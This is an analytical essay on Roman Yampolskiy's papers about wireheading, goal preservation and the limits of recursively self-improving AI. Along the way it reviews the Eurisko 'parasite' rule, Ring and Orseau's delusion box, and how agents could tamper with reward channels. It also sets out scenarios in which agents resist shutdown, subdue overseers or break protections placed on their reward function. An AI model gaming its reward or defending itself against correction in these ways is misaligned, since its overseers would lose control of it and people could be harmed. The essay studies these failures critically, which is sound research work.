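# Roman Yampolskiy on limits of recursive self-improvement and utility function security

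## Wireheading and goal preservation before 2013

Roman Yampolskiy is a computer scientist at the University of Louisville who works on AI safety and cybersecurity. He argued in *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents* (2014) that a machine able to rewrite itself may corrupt its own goals. In a 2015 survey, he collected the physical, computational and logical limits on software that repeatedly improves itself.

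Both papers rely on a few terms. A *utility function* is a rule that assigns a number to each outcome, and an agent (any system that picks actions) tries to make that number as high as it can. A *reward signal* is the score an agent receives while acting. It may stand in for the designers' goal, but it can fail to match that goal. *Wireheading* is getting reward by acting directly on the reward mechanism instead of doing what the designers meant the reward to measure.

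*Self-modification* is an agent changing its own program, including its goals, memory or way of choosing. *Goal preservation* means that the agent keeps the same final goals through such changes, or passes them on to the successors it builds. *Recursive self-improvement* (RSI) is a process in which each version is better at producing the next one, and a *seed AI* is the first program able to start it. Goal preservation matters most in RSI because a small drift in an early version's goals carries over into all later versions.

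### Rats and Eurisko

The word "wirehead" goes back to neuroscience. In 1954 James Olds and Peter Milner published experiments in which they ran an electrode into a reward area of a rat's brain and gave the rat a lever that delivered a small current, which it pressed repeatedly. Yampolskiy, relying on a 2012 account by Pearce, writes that rats would cross an electrified grid to reach the lever, and that they lost interest in food, water, sleep and sex and died early.

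More than twenty years later, a program called Eurisko did something comparable. Douglas Lenat built it in the late 1970s to make discoveries in many fields, and let it rewrite its own heuristics (rules of thumb about what to try) and goals. Lenat would leave it running overnight and often find it in the morning in a mode he described as "dead". Eurisko had changed its rules of judgment so that making no errors counted for as much as making productive discoveries. It could avoid errors by doing nothing, so it did nothing for the rest of the night.

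Another problem came from a single rule. Eurisko rated its rules by how often they had contributed to a good result. One rule that arose did nothing but look for highly rated rules and add itself to the list of rules that had proposed them. This "parasite" seemed partly responsible for anything good that happened in the system, so its rating became very high.

The parasite is wireheading in the strict sense, because the rating rose without the work it was meant to measure. The overnight shutdown is better described as a failure of goal preservation, since the goal itself changed and Eurisko then actually met the new one. Lenat responded by moving the scoring code out of the part Eurisko could edit. Yampolskiy called machine examples very rare, and both of his came from Eurisko. They don't settle the main dispute, which is whether goals would stay stable. The theorists who expected stability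 had in mind agents that work out the consequences of an edit before making it, whereas by Lenat's account it emerged only after the edit that idleness would satisfy Eurisko's new rules.

### Why a rational agent would keep its goals

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a theorist of AI risk, argued for goal preservation with a parable in 2011. Gandhi is offered a pill that would make him want to kill people. He refuses it because he does not want to kill people now and can foresee that the pill would make him more likely to do so. Yudkowsky took this to support a "folk theorem" that, in ordinary circumstances, rational agents change themselves only in ways that keep their preferences over final outcomes. The parable assumes that Gandhi predicts the pill's effect correctly and judges that effect by the preferences he has before taking it.

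Stephen Omohundro had already made the argument in a more general form in *The basic AI drives* (2008) and in a short conference talk, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009). He started with why an AI should have a utility function at all. Inconsistent preferences waste resources. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles, burning fuel without ever ending up better off by their own standards. A system that can inspect its own code has a reason to remove such inconsistencies. It also has a reason to state its goals explicitly, because its later versions will modify themselves too. Similar reasoning leads it to protect those goals, since a subtle change to them would, by its present standards, spoil all its future behaviour.

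Omohundro's test case is a chess machine that keeps a count in memory of the games it has won. Editing the count is much easier than winning games. Whether the machine will do so depends on whether its utility function refers to the counter or to actual wins. As an invented example, suppose the machine has 100 hours left. An hour of chess produces half a win on average and raises the counter by the same amount. An hour of editing memory adds 1,000 to the counter but wins no games.

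| Use of the 100 hours | Utility if it counts games won | Utility if it reads the counter |
|---|---|---|
| Play chess | 50 | 50 |
| Raise the counter | 0 | 100,000 |

A machine that values games won will play chess, while one that values the counter reading will edit its memory. Suppose the chess-playing machine could also swap its utility function for the one that reads the counter. After the swap, it would spend all 100 hours editing memory, a future worth 100,000 under the new function. But the machine evaluates the swap with its current function, which counts games won and assigns that future a value of 0, so it keeps playing chess.

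That is the core of the case for goal preservation, and it is valid given its two conditions. But an agent can preserve its goal perfectly and still be useless to the people who built it. The counter-reading machine preserves its goal just as firmly. If offered a switch to valuing games won, it would decline, because it would expect a reading of 50 if it switched and 100,000 if it didn't. It still wireheads, because its utility function assigns the highest value to doing so.

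Omohundro allowed three exceptions to goal preservation, all of which arise because a utility function has to be stored in physical memory. An agent whose utility is the length of time its stored utility function has the value zero does best by overwriting that function with zero. An agent short of storage might delete parts of the function that it never expects to use. He thought neither case likely in practice. He found the third exception, which he credited to Carl Shulman, more interesting. It comes from game theory. An agent in a conflict may gain by adding a preference for costly retribution to its utility function and showing the new function to its opponent, who then has to take the threat seriously. In all three cases the agent's present goals favour the change, so the same reasoning that normally leads an agent to preserve its goals leads it to alter them.

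### Agents that can falsify their inputs

A real machine must work out its utility from its observations and memory alone, even when that utility is as easy to state as "games won". In *Learning What to Value*, Dewey (2011) argued that reinforcement learners, agents built to maximise expected reward, have a goal that does not match human goals. He proposed an alternative, the observation-utility maximizer, which assigns a utility to its whole history of interaction with the world and picks the action with the highest expected utility over the histories that might follow. It evaluates those histories with its current utility function U, whatever function it may have later, so it is unlikely to gain by rewriting U or by editing its memories to deceive its future self.

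Dewey acknowledged that tampering with the sensors is a harder case. He answered that the tampering leaves evidence in the interaction history, and that a properly designed U will treat observations as unreliable once that evidence is there, so his answer depends heavily on how U is designed.

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau examined agents without that safeguard. They modelled them on AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical agent, which is optimal in a precise sense but which no computer can run. According to LessWrong's *Delusion Box*, Yudkowsky had earlier argued that AIXI would find ways to control its own reward channel. Ring and Orseau placed a "delusion box" between the agent and the world. The box is a small program that can replace observations before they reach the agent, and the agent writes it as part of each action. At the start, the box lets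 everything through unchanged.

A reinforcement learner receives its reward as part of its observations, so it can set the box to output a constant reward of 1. Let P be the probability the agent gives to the box existing, and r the average reward it expects without using the box, on a scale from 0 to 1. Using the box is worth at least P. Leaving it alone is worth at most P·r + (1 − P), which generously assumes full reward in a world without a box. The agent therefore uses the box once P exceeds 1/(2 − r), if not sooner. If it expects half the maximum reward without the box, it needs to be two-thirds sure that the box exists. If it expects 0.9, it needs to be about 91 percent sure, and it can become that confident by exploring the environment.

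Ring and Orseau found the same weakness in two other designs:

- The goal-seeking agent gets its utility from observations that indicate success, and the utility halves with each step of delay. If honest success takes ten steps and faking the right observations takes four, a probability of just over 1 in 64 that the box exists is enough.
- The prediction-seeking agent scores by predicting its next input, so it has the box produce a sequence that it can predict without error.

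Only the knowledge-seeking agent resisted the delusion box, because it gains when observations rule out hypotheses about the world, and data it has written for itself rules out nothing about the world beyond the box. Ring and Orseau presented most of these results as "statements" backed by "arguments" rather than full proofs, but the reasoning in the reinforcement-learning case is hard to fault.

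They then allowed the environment to read and overwrite the agent's code, and defined a survival agent, which gets utility 1 at each step where its code is still the original and 0 otherwise. Under some simplifying conditions, an optimal reinforcement learner with a delusion box behaves exactly like this survival agent. The box already guarantees full reward, so the agent can lose reward only by losing the code that operates the box. A wireheading machine may therefore be dangerous, because it has a reason to defend itself.

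A companion paper, Orseau and Ring's *Self-modification and mortality in artificial agents* (2011), introduced the Simpleton Gambit. As LessWrong's *Simpleton Gambit* explains, the agent can get an extremely high reward if it rewrites itself so that it can only ever take a default action. An agent that accepts because it is mistaken about the offer ends up with very little and cannot recover. Yampolskiy summarizes their results as showing that goal-seeking and knowledge-seeking agents will modify their code under pressure from the environment, while the survival agent will not. This is consistent with Yudkowsky's parable, because an agent that takes a good enough offer is, like Gandhi, choosing what its present utility function ranks first. Yampolskiy's summary is mistaken on one point. He says the reinforcement learner uses the delusion box to modify its code, but in Ring and Orseau's model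 the box alters the agent's inputs, not its code.

### Utility computed from a model of the world

In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2012) proposed a way to avoid the delusion box problem. His agent first infers the most probable model of its environment from its past actions and observations. It then computes utility from the state of the modelled world, averaging over whatever it cannot observe directly. Hibbard uses his dogs as an example. He can't see them, but he believes they are resting in the kitchen and cares whether they are happy. Interfering with his own eyes and ears would not help the dogs and would leave him less sure how they were.

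One of his two worked examples quantifies that loss. A true-or-false variable in the environment holds its value for four steps and then takes a new one at random. The agent scores 1 whenever its previous action matches the variable. If it leaves its observations unaltered, it is sure to be right on three steps out of four and has an even chance on the other, for an average of (3 + 0.5)/4 = 0.875. If it overwrites its observations, it loses track of the variable and its average falls to 0.5, so it has no reason to delude itself.

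Hibbard explained why this is compatible with Ring and Orseau's results. Their agents drew utility from observations alone, while his utility function also depends on the agent's actions, without which the agent could not account for what it lost by blinding itself. He also acknowledged limits. His two examples do not prove a theorem about agents in general. The designers must describe in advance what the agent should look for in a model it has not yet learned (say, "John Smith" and his health), and the description may match nothing. In a fully deterministic world, an agent with an accurate model gains nothing from continuing to observe.

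A model-based agent might still edit its utility function into one that permits self-delusion. Hibbard's Proposition 4 rules this out for an agent that chooses, at every step, both an action and the policy it will follow next, a policy being a complete rule for acting. The value of policy π after history h is

v(π, h) = u(h) + γ · v(π′, ha′)

where a′ is the action taken, π′ the policy that takes over, and γ a discount factor between 0 and 1. The function u stays the same throughout, whichever policy takes over. Suppose some other policy had a strictly higher value than the current one. Then at some later point it would have to beat the choice the current policy makes there. By definition the current policy makes the best available choice at every point, so there can be no such rival. The proof assumes a constant discount, an environment with no access to the agent's program, and an agent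 that switches only for a strict gain. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, later gave their own formal version of Omohundro's argument, in the setting of general reinforcement learning.

The proposition is sound, but its most important premise is in the notation. Using a single u in the formula for every future policy assumes that the agent judges its successors by its present goals. The proof adds that nothing further can go wrong if the agent finds the best choice each time.

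Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine has the same requirement built into its design. The program searches for proofs about itself and rewrites its code only after proving that the new version has strictly higher utility. According to Hibbard, Schmidhuber concluded in 2009 that the machine can rewrite its utility function only after proving the change useful by the standard of its current one. Eurisko's overnight edit would have had to pass that test. However, Ring and Orseau remark in a footnote that a Gödel machine would not keep an agent from using the delusion box to alter its inputs.

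By 2012, the usual position was that reinforcement learners might wirehead but other kinds of agents would not. In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) accepted that existing reward-driven agents might hijack their own reward functions, but said that the advanced AI they had in mind would instead have a utility function encoding value for states of affairs.

Such an agent needs an accurate picture of those states. Hibbard did not consider this a special weakness. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, a plain-language version of his argument, he pointed out that mistaking a pistol for a hair dryer is a more urgent problem for a person than wireheading. But he conceded at the end of the 2012 paper that an agent may make a mistake, or may fail to stop other agents from corrupting it. Yampolskiy based his reply on the first possibility,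 arguing that no real agent can predict the effects of its own modifications without error.

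## The 2014 paper on utility function security

Yampolskiy began with people who wirehead in a loose sense. A counterfeiter, a student who hacks into a school computer to change a grade and a company that pays for good reviews all collect a reward without doing the work that is supposed to earn it. He expected capable machines to find similar shortcuts.

### What a machine could tamper with

The most direct target is the reward channel. If a system has an "administer reward" button, it can learn to trigger the circuit behind the button, or take over part of its surroundings to the same effect. Yampolskiy warned that a machine that wants the largest possible total could become dangerous because it may keep turning matter into memory to store a larger number. He also warned that a machine that wants to secure its supply of reward may subdue or kill the people who could interrupt it. This fits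 Ring and Orseau's result that a learner with a delusion box behaves like an agent whose goal is survival. Designers could punish the machine by subtracting points, but Yampolskiy had no reason to think it would find this painful, and he warned that taking back points it had already collected might provoke a dangerous defensive reaction.

The machine could also replace a demanding goal with a trivial one, or with something that would happen anyway. Or it might keep the goal but increase the rewards, giving itself a million points for an act that used to earn one, until it spends all its time adjusting rewards. Multiplying every reward by a million wouldn't change the ranking of actions, so behaviour would change only if some rewards rose more than others. Yampolskiy expected the relative values to shift, and thought the machine's behaviour would then become unpredictable.

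He also listed a system that finds a simple action with a small immediate payoff and repeats it forever, like the scripts that collect points in online games. This system maximises the bad reward its designers gave it, without tampering with anything.

A third target is the agent's model of the world. A goal defined in terms of one model may stop making sense once the agent learns a better one, which Peter de Blanc called an ontological crisis. Yampolskiy added that a clever agent might cause such a crisis on purpose to disable part of its reward mechanism. It could also build and enter a virtual world where its task is already complete, which is a version of the delusion box.

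Finally, the machine could alter the humans who give the reward. If it earns points for making people happy, it could change them, psychologically or physically, until they are happy with the world as it is. Yampolskiy noted that people would much rather change the world to fit their values than change their values to fit the world, but a machine could change that preference too. Outsiders may also tamper with a machine, for example by reprogramming an enemy's military robot. Yampolskiy suggested profiling a machine's behaviour to detect such changes.

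### The proposed defences

Several of the defences Yampolskiy reviewed are meant to stop the agent from editing its goal. The simplest is to hide, encrypt or hardwire the reward function, as Lenat did after Eurisko's failures. Yampolskiy expected this to work for early systems and for any system below human level, but to backfire with a superintelligent one. Lack of access might make the system less capable, and the system would probably break the protection or find a third party to do so. If it discovered that its designers had restricted it, it might also put pressure on them.

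A softer version lets the agent edit its reward function but restores the original after a short time. The agent could then keep making temporary edits and end up in the same state. Another proposal gives the agent a built-in revulsion against such edits, but Yampolskiy thought this had much the same weaknesses as hiding the function. Stuart Armstrong's idea of *utility indifference* adjusts the reward function so that the agent neither gains nor loses from a particular event, in this case a change to its own goal. Yampolskiy objected that the agent could get around this by acting indirectly or through other agents.

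Most of these objections apply only to an agent that gains something by getting past the barrier, such as a reward maximiser. An agent that judges every change by its present utility function usually gains nothing, so the objections have little force against the designs that Omohundro and Hibbard defended. Another drawback of indifference, which Yampolskiy did not mention, is that an agent indifferent to changes in its goal has no reason to guard against accidental ones.

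Two other proposals rely on outside pressure. The first is external rules, like the law, religion and counselling that human societies use to restrain drug use and gambling. Yampolskiy doubted that such rules would work well on machines, though a network of connected minds might do better, since a mind that had not received the extra reward could notice and correct one that had. The second is competition, which might help because machines that wirehead would stagnate and lose out to those that don't. He thought this plausible up to about human level, but a superintelligence might end up as a "singleton", a single decision-maker with no rivals.

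The remaining designs change how the agent gets its goal. Dewey's agent starts with a large pool of possible utility functions and learns from its observations how much weight to give each. Yampolskiy worried that it might learn to value the wrong thing. In *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Everitt and Hutter developed a related design in which the agent treats reward as evidence about the utility function it should have. A constraint on its actions, defined in terms of its beliefs, removes the incentive to wirehead. That deals with tampering, but the agent can still learn the wrong goal from untampered evidence.

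The last of these designs, Hibbard's, binds the utility function to a learned model of the real world. Yampolskiy agreed with the aim, because an agent that pursues a proxy will take shortcuts, but wrote that it was "not obvious" how to achieve it. His doubt was fair, since Hibbard had worked out the method only for two toy environments.

### The 99 percent argument

The final entry on Yampolskiy's list of solutions was the view that a sufficiently rational agent needs no special protection, because it will foresee what a change to its goal would do and refuse. He called this the currently accepted belief, quoted Dewey, Hibbard, Omohundro, Schmidhuber and Yudkowsky in its support, and then attacked the assumption about foresight:

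1. The agent must predict the consequences of each change to itself.
2. The universe is chaotic, and a single quantum event can affect everything else, so perfect prediction is impossible. The best an agent can do is to be right with high probability.
3. Suppose it is right 99 percent of the time, which would be superhuman. Then on average one self-modification decision in 100 is wrong and leads to an unsafe change.
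4. A superintelligent machine will make trillions of decisions per second. It will therefore "go astray as soon as it is turned on".

In Yudkowsky's parable, Gandhi knows what the pill does, but someone who finds a pill in real life does not, and Yampolskiy thought it next to impossible to analyze its effects perfectly. He added that whether an agent judges a change to be good depends on how far ahead it looks, since a change that helps at first may do greater harm later.

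The first two steps are right that certainty is out of reach, but the agent has less to predict than they imply. To judge a change to its own code, it needs to know whether the new program will still choose by the same utility function, not how the universe will unfold. It can prove this for some changes, such as a faster sorting routine that returns the same output. The agent also wrote the pill itself and can read every line, though it could read a complicated program without knowing everything the program will do.

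If each change carries a 1 percent risk of error and the errors are independent, the chance of making n changes without an error is 0.99ⁿ. That chance falls below one half at the 69th change, to about 37 percent after 100 changes, and to about 0.004 percent after 1,000. Better accuracy only delays the result. With an error rate of one in a trillion and a trillion changes per second, the chance of at least one error in the first second is still 63 percent. Any constant, independent risk becomes a near certainty if the agent takes it often enough, so the argument does not depend on the figure of 99 percent, though it does depend on several other assumptions.

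One assumption is that every decision is a self-modification. Yampolskiy took his error rate from decisions about self-modification but multiplied it by the number of all decisions. Most decisions a machine makes, such as which chess move to play, don't change its program. If a machine changed its program once a day, the 69 changes would take ten weeks.

The calculation also treats errors as independent. Suppose instead that the agent's method of checking changes has a 99 percent chance of being sound, so that it never errs, and a 1 percent chance of being broken, so that it always errs. The average error rate is still 1 percent, but the agent has a 99 percent chance of making no errors, however many changes it makes. Real errors probably fall somewhere between fully independent and fully correlated. Shared causes don't always help, because an agent with a broken check will miss the errors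 the check was meant to catch.

Not every error damages the goal. An agent may misjudge how much memory a change will save, or may reject a safe change. If one error in 1,000 affects the goal, the even-odds point moves from 69 changes to about 69,000. At machine speed, this only delays the damage. Yampolskiy gave no formal model of an agent that errs in this way. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (2020) later supplied one.

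The most important assumption is that the agent can neither decline a change nor undo it. Being able to decline makes a large difference. Suppose utility runs from 0 to 1, a future with a corrupted goal is worth 0 by the agent's present standards, and the agent expects utility V if it never changes itself again. If the agent knows its own error rate and plans well, its plan must have an expected utility of at least V, because it could have declined every change. That expected utility cannot exceed P, the probability that the goal survives, since utility is at most 1 if the goal survives and 0 if it doesn't. So P is at least V. An agent that expects 0.9 without further changes will therefore accept at most a 10 percent total risk of corrupting its goal, however many changes it makes.

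By the same calculation, an agent with a V of 0.1 may rationally accept a risk of up to 90 percent. The calculation does not protect an agent that overestimates its own accuracy.

Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argued more broadly that an AI able to improve itself would have the same reasons to fear its improved version as people have to fear advanced AI, so it should decline to do so until it can align its successor. Salib also argued that the order in which abilities emerge matters. A system that can rewrite itself before it can recognise the risk may go ahead, which is roughly what Eurisko did.

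Undoing a change is harder than declining one, because once the goal has changed, the agent judges by the new goal and may see nothing to repair. The check therefore has to come before the change or from outside the agent. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) showed how effective checking beforehand can be, using the Towers of Hanoi puzzle. The paper starts from much the same observation as Yampolskiy, that a system with a 1 percent error rate per step should fail after about 100 steps. Meyerson and colleagues split the task into single moves, had a language model answer each one repeatedly, and accepted an answer only when it was k votes ahead of every other. Their system made more than a million moves without an error.

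In their simplified model, an answer that is right with probability p wins the vote with probability pᵏ/(pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ), where k is the lead needed to win. With p = 0.99, a lead of four votes cuts the risk of error per step to about one in 96 million, which gives a 99 percent chance of completing a million steps without error. A lead of seven votes would do the same for a trillion steps. However, errors must be independent across votes, and each step must be small enough that the right answer is the most likely one. Judging whether a rewrite preserves a goal is a much less clearly defined task than moving a disk, and copies of one agent may share a misunderstanding.

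No fixed level of accuracy is enough forever, but the total risk can stay small if the risk per change falls fast enough. For example, the error rate at the nth change could be 0.01/n², which is 1 percent at the first change, 0.25 percent at the second and one in a million at the hundredth.

| Changes made | Chance of no error, constant 1 percent risk | Chance of no error, risk of 0.01/n² |
|---|---|---|
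| 1 | 99% | 99% |
| 10 | 90.4% | 98.5% |
| 100 | 36.6% | 98.4% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 98.4% |

The right-hand column never drops below 98.3 percent, because the chance of at least one error cannot exceed the sum of the individual risks, and the risks of 0.01/n² add up to about 0.0164 over infinitely many changes. This holds even if the errors are not independent.

Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, used the same principle for agents that edit their own prompts, code and tools while the language model stays fixed. Their agent adopts a change only after tests on a validation set indicate a real gain. If the error bounds for the steps sum to at most β, the guaranteed gains from all adopted changes accumulate with probability at least 1 − β, even if the steps are not independent.

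They also found that as performance nears its maximum, reliably confirming ever smaller gains can take more and more evaluation, so an agent that works this way could not adopt changes at anything like a trillion per second. They measured gains against a fixed reward, so their theorem does not cover an agent that rewrites its own reward.

Yampolskiy therefore showed only that an agent will eventually corrupt its goal if it keeps making changes that each carry the same independent risk of corrupting it. He did not show that a capable agent would keep making such changes, and an agent that understood his argument would have a good reason not to.

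### The meta-goal and the analogy with drugs

Yampolskiy's second argument does not assume any mistakes. He suggested that an agent that fully understands its own design may realise that its overall "meta-goal" is to fulfil goals in general, whatever its utility function specifies. It could then satisfy the meta-goal by switching to goals that are easier to achieve and give more reward.

The reply is that nothing in the agent's present utility function favours the switch. Any such agent pursues whatever goal it has, but that fact describes how the agent works and doesn't add a term to its utility function. Omohundro's chess machine can know this about itself and still have no reason to switch.

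The argument does apply to a particular kind of design. Everitt and colleagues described a chess-playing agent that finds a bug in its text interface and submits a command that sets its utility to 1 whatever happens. The command looks perfect to an agent that scores future events with the utility function it will have then, instead of its current one. Such an agent has something like Yampolskiy's meta-goal because its designers built it that way, perhaps by accident.

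Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) later proposed a different exception in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function*. They argued that an agent might change its utility function to become better at bargaining, cooperating or resisting blackmail. As in Shulman's example of costly retribution, the change serves the agent's present goals, so it doesn't support the idea that an agent would switch goals only because the new one is easier.

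Yampolskiy raised human drug use as the obvious objection to the accepted view that rational agents refuse to wirehead. He answered that people have no explicit reward function and choose their goals arbitrarily, so without a real goal, wireheading is as valid as anything else. As direct support, he cited a 2010 study by Kanazawa and Hellberg that found more intelligent people were more likely to experiment with drugs, since an intelligent agent without a set goal would explore more. He wrote that someone with a goal they would not give up for anything is "essentially wirehead proof". He also observed that people devoted to a cause, such as Gandhi and Mother Teresa, are less prone to wireheading, while those who have achieved or lost a great goal are more prone to it.

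The evidence is thin, because a correlation between intelligence and drug use does not show that the users lacked goals, and the rest is anecdote. Even if the explanation is right, it supports the opposing view. An agent that judges every change by an explicit utility function is the extreme case of a person who would not give up a goal for anything, so the analogy applies only to machines whose goals are as loose as ours.

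Hibbard gave his own answer in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*. He avoids becoming a methamphetamine addict because he predicts, using his model of the world, that he would stop valuing his health and his wife, which he values now.

Yampolskiy later helped test the comparison on simple learning agents. In *Emergence of addictive behaviors*, Behzadan, Yampolskiy and Munir changed the video game Snake so that a "drug" seed appeared next to the healthy one. They derived conditions under which the learner becomes addicted and showed in simulations that this can happen. However, their agents were reinforcement learners, which both sides already agreed can wirehead.

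### Literal obedience

A machine that never wireheads can still do harm by obeying an order too literally, which Nick Bostrom called *perverse instantiation*. Yampolskiy wrote that a superintelligence told to "make all people happy" might lobotomise everyone, surgically fix smiles on their faces, or kill them all, since nobody would then be unhappy. Volunteers on the Open-Source Wish Project had tried to phrase wishes safely, but critics still found their long paragraph wishing for immortality too vague. Yampolskiy proposed an unambiguous language, perhaps based on engineered languages such as Loglan and Lojban, that was precise enough to define states of the universe down to subatomic particles. He conceded that this would help only with a machine that takes orders literally. A hostile one would look for the worst outcome the wording allowed, a benevolent one with common sense would hardly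 need orders, and longer formal wishes offer more chances of a critical mistake. The proposal also leaves people to work out which goal they want, because killing everyone would satisfy some unambiguous definitions of universal happiness.

### "Unsolved" in 2014, "will choose" in 2015

Yampolskiy concluded in the 2014 paper that wireheading "remains an unsolved problem" for sufficiently capable machines that are rational and improve themselves, although many researchers expected such machines to refuse to wirehead. He wrote that nothing prevents a smart system from trying to improve its reward mechanism to serve its current goal and corrupting it by mistake. His arguments support this modest conclusion, since they show that the accepted view relied on a degree of foresight that nobody had demonstrated a real machine could have.

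A year later, in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (2015), he described the result differently, citing the 2014 paper as concluding that "such machines will choose to 'wirehead'". He was similarly blunt about reward-based systems in an interview that year, *Will Machines Have Mental Illness?*, saying that "pretty much any intelligent enough system will figure out how to game the system". Yet he also republished the text of the 2014 paper in 2015, as a chapter of his book *Artificial Superintelligence*.

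The stronger version does not follow from the 99 percent argument. An agent that corrupts its goal through a wrong prediction has not chosen to wirehead, and its new goal may be as hard to achieve as the original.

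## The 2015 paper on the limits of recursive self-improvement

Yampolskiy's 2015 paper lists wireheading as one of many obstacles to recursive self-improvement. Most of the paper deals with how far a machine could improve itself, whatever its goals. He posted the full text on arXiv and presented much of it that July at the AGI-15 conference in Berlin as two shorter papers, *Analysis of Types of Self-Improving Software* and *On the Limits of Recursively Self-Improving AGI*.

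### Three levels

Yampolskiy sorted software that changes itself into three levels:

- *Self-modification* changes the code without making it better. Some computer viruses rewrite themselves to escape detection, while the underlying algorithm stays the same.
- *Self-improvement* makes a program better at its task, usually by tuning. A genetic algorithm, for example, breeds candidate solutions and keeps the ones that score best.
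- *Recursive self-improvement* also makes the program better at improving itself. It could replace the original algorithm with a completely different one, and do so many times.

Each level is a subset of the one before it, though Yampolskiy treated them as separate classes. The term "self-modification" has a narrower meaning here than in the debate about goals, where it includes improvements.

His example of the middle level is a compiler that optimises programs for speed and then compiles its own source code. The first pass might make it 20 percent faster and the second 3 percent, and after a few more passes it gains nothing. A faster compiler still makes the same kinds of optimisations, and the earlier passes have already made them. Gaining 20 percent on every pass would make it more than six times as fast after ten passes.

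The philosopher David Chalmers had argued by induction that a machine able to build a slightly better machine starts a chain that leads to superintelligence. Yampolskiy noted that this argument assumes each gain in intelligence brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design the next machine. This assumption fails for the compiler. Adding hardware doesn't count as recursive self-improvement either, since a system that buys more memory is no better at improving itself. To count, it would have to invent a faster kind of memory.

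### Limits that are certain but distant

Programs run on hardware, and physics limits how fast hardware can compute and how much energy it needs. Yampolskiy cited work by Jacob Bekenstein, Seth Lloyd and others but left out their figures because his argument depended only on a limit existing. He added that more complex systems need more matter, so the amount of matter in the universe caps the intelligence that anyone could build. This limit is the most certain in the paper but also the least restrictive, and Yampolskiy called it "obviously far away". It means that self-improvement must eventually end, but it doesn't limit how fast improvement happens before then.

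Some problems also leave no room for improvement. In 2007, researchers worked out how to play checkers perfectly, so no future program can play it better. There are other problems that no program can solve, however intelligent it is, such as deciding for every program whether it will ever stop.

Problems such as finding the shortest route through many cities fall between these extremes. The time needed to solve them exactly seems to grow exponentially with the size of the problem. If the complexity classes P and NP differ, as most theorists believe, no fast method solves all such problems exactly. Yampolskiy concluded that, in that case, better solutions will come from more hardware rather than higher intelligence.

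That doesn't follow. Suppose a machine has time for 2⁶⁰ steps, and its method takes 2ⁿ steps on a problem of size n. It can then solve problems up to size 60. Hardware a thousand times faster would raise that limit to about 70. A better method that takes 1.5ⁿ steps, which is still exponential, would raise it to 102 on the old hardware.

### Checking a successor

A machine that rewrites itself needs to check whether the new version is better, and Yampolskiy listed several reasons why it may be unable to do so.

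By Rice's theorem, no single procedure can decide for every possible program whether it has a given non-trivial property of behaviour, such as playing chess well. If a program runs an arbitrary computation before playing chess, the chess begins only if the computation ends. No procedure can tell in every case whether a computation ends, so none can tell in every case whether the chess will begin. This is a serious problem for a machine that searches through all possible programs. A machine that writes its own successor can restrict itself to programs whose behaviour it can prove, though it will then reject some good ones. Yampolskiy accepted that programs designed for a specific purpose avoid the problem.

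Löb's theorem applies to formal systems strong enough for arithmetic. If such a system can prove the sentence "if P is provable here, then P is true", it can already prove P. A consistent system therefore cannot prove that everything it proves is true, because proving "if 0 = 1 is provable here, then 0 = 1 is true" would let it prove that 0 = 1. This is an obstacle for a machine that will hand over control only after proving that its successor's reasoning is sound. If the successor reasons in the same formal system, the machine can't produce that proof. It could produce one for a successor that uses a weaker system, but then each generation would be able to prove less than the last. The theorem rules out only this blanket guarantee. The machine can still check its successor's proofs one at a time, or rely on a good track record and accept some risk.

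The *procrastination paradox* occurs when a machine trusts its successor too much. Suppose a machine must make a certain change at some point, and it doesn't matter when. It reasons that its successor will make the change tomorrow, so it can wait. The successor reasons the same way, and the change never happens. Yampolskiy wrote that the paradox "will also prevent" a system from modifying its code. This is too strong, because the paradox arises only if the machine loses nothing by waiting. A machine that would achieve more each day with better code loses a day's gain for each day it waits.

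The difficulty that matters most in practice is how to test an intelligence greater than one's own. Yampolskiy pointed out that one program may be better at chess and another at poker, and argued that every change involves a trade-off of this sort. This is slightly overstated, since a faster sorting routine may make nothing else worse. He also cited Hugo de Garis's point that no higher module exists to judge changes to a system's top-level structures.

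Matt Mahoney, known for his work on data compression, had worried about the same problem on SL4, a mailing list about superhuman AI. In *Is there a model for RSI?* (2008), he observed that nobody knows how to test for IQs above 200. Five days later, he suggested using tests that are hard to pass but easy to mark. For example, factoring the product of two 1,000-digit primes is very hard, but checking the answer takes one multiplication. Similarly, a computer can check some proofs that it could not find itself.

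He then raised objections to his own idea. Nobody had proved that such problems are hard, and choosing hard ones seemed to take as much intelligence as solving them. However, a machine doesn't need a proof of hardness to compare two versions of itself. If the new version can factor numbers that the old one couldn't, it is better at factoring, though not necessarily more intelligent in general.

Later work supports Yampolskiy here. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, surveyed 1,250 papers and found that every kind of self-improvement is limited by the reliability of whatever judges the result. Systems that train on their own output improve in code and mathematics, where they can check answers, and get worse where they cannot. Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, explain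 why. If the same family of models proposes a change and scores it, a rising score may mean only that the models have become more self-consistent. They argue that the standard has to come from outside those models, such as from an experiment or a proof checker.

### Mahoney's result

Yampolskiy also relied on a theorem by Mahoney about *algorithmic complexity* (also called Kolmogorov complexity), the length of the shortest program that produces a given object. Mahoney modelled RSI as a sequence of programs P₁, P₂, P₃, … in which each program outputs the next, which is better at reaching a fixed goal.

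Anyone who has the first program can produce the nth by running P₁ to get P₂, running P₂ to get P₃, and stopping at the right place. The only extra information needed is the number n, which takes about log₂ n bits to write down. So

K(Pₙ) ≤ log₂ n + C

where K is algorithmic complexity and C is a constant that covers P₁ and the instructions for running the sequence. After a million rewrites, log₂ n is about 20 bits, or less than three characters of ordinary text. A billion rewrites bring it to about 30. Yampolskiy took this to imply that RSI could gain only a very limited amount of knowledge in practice.

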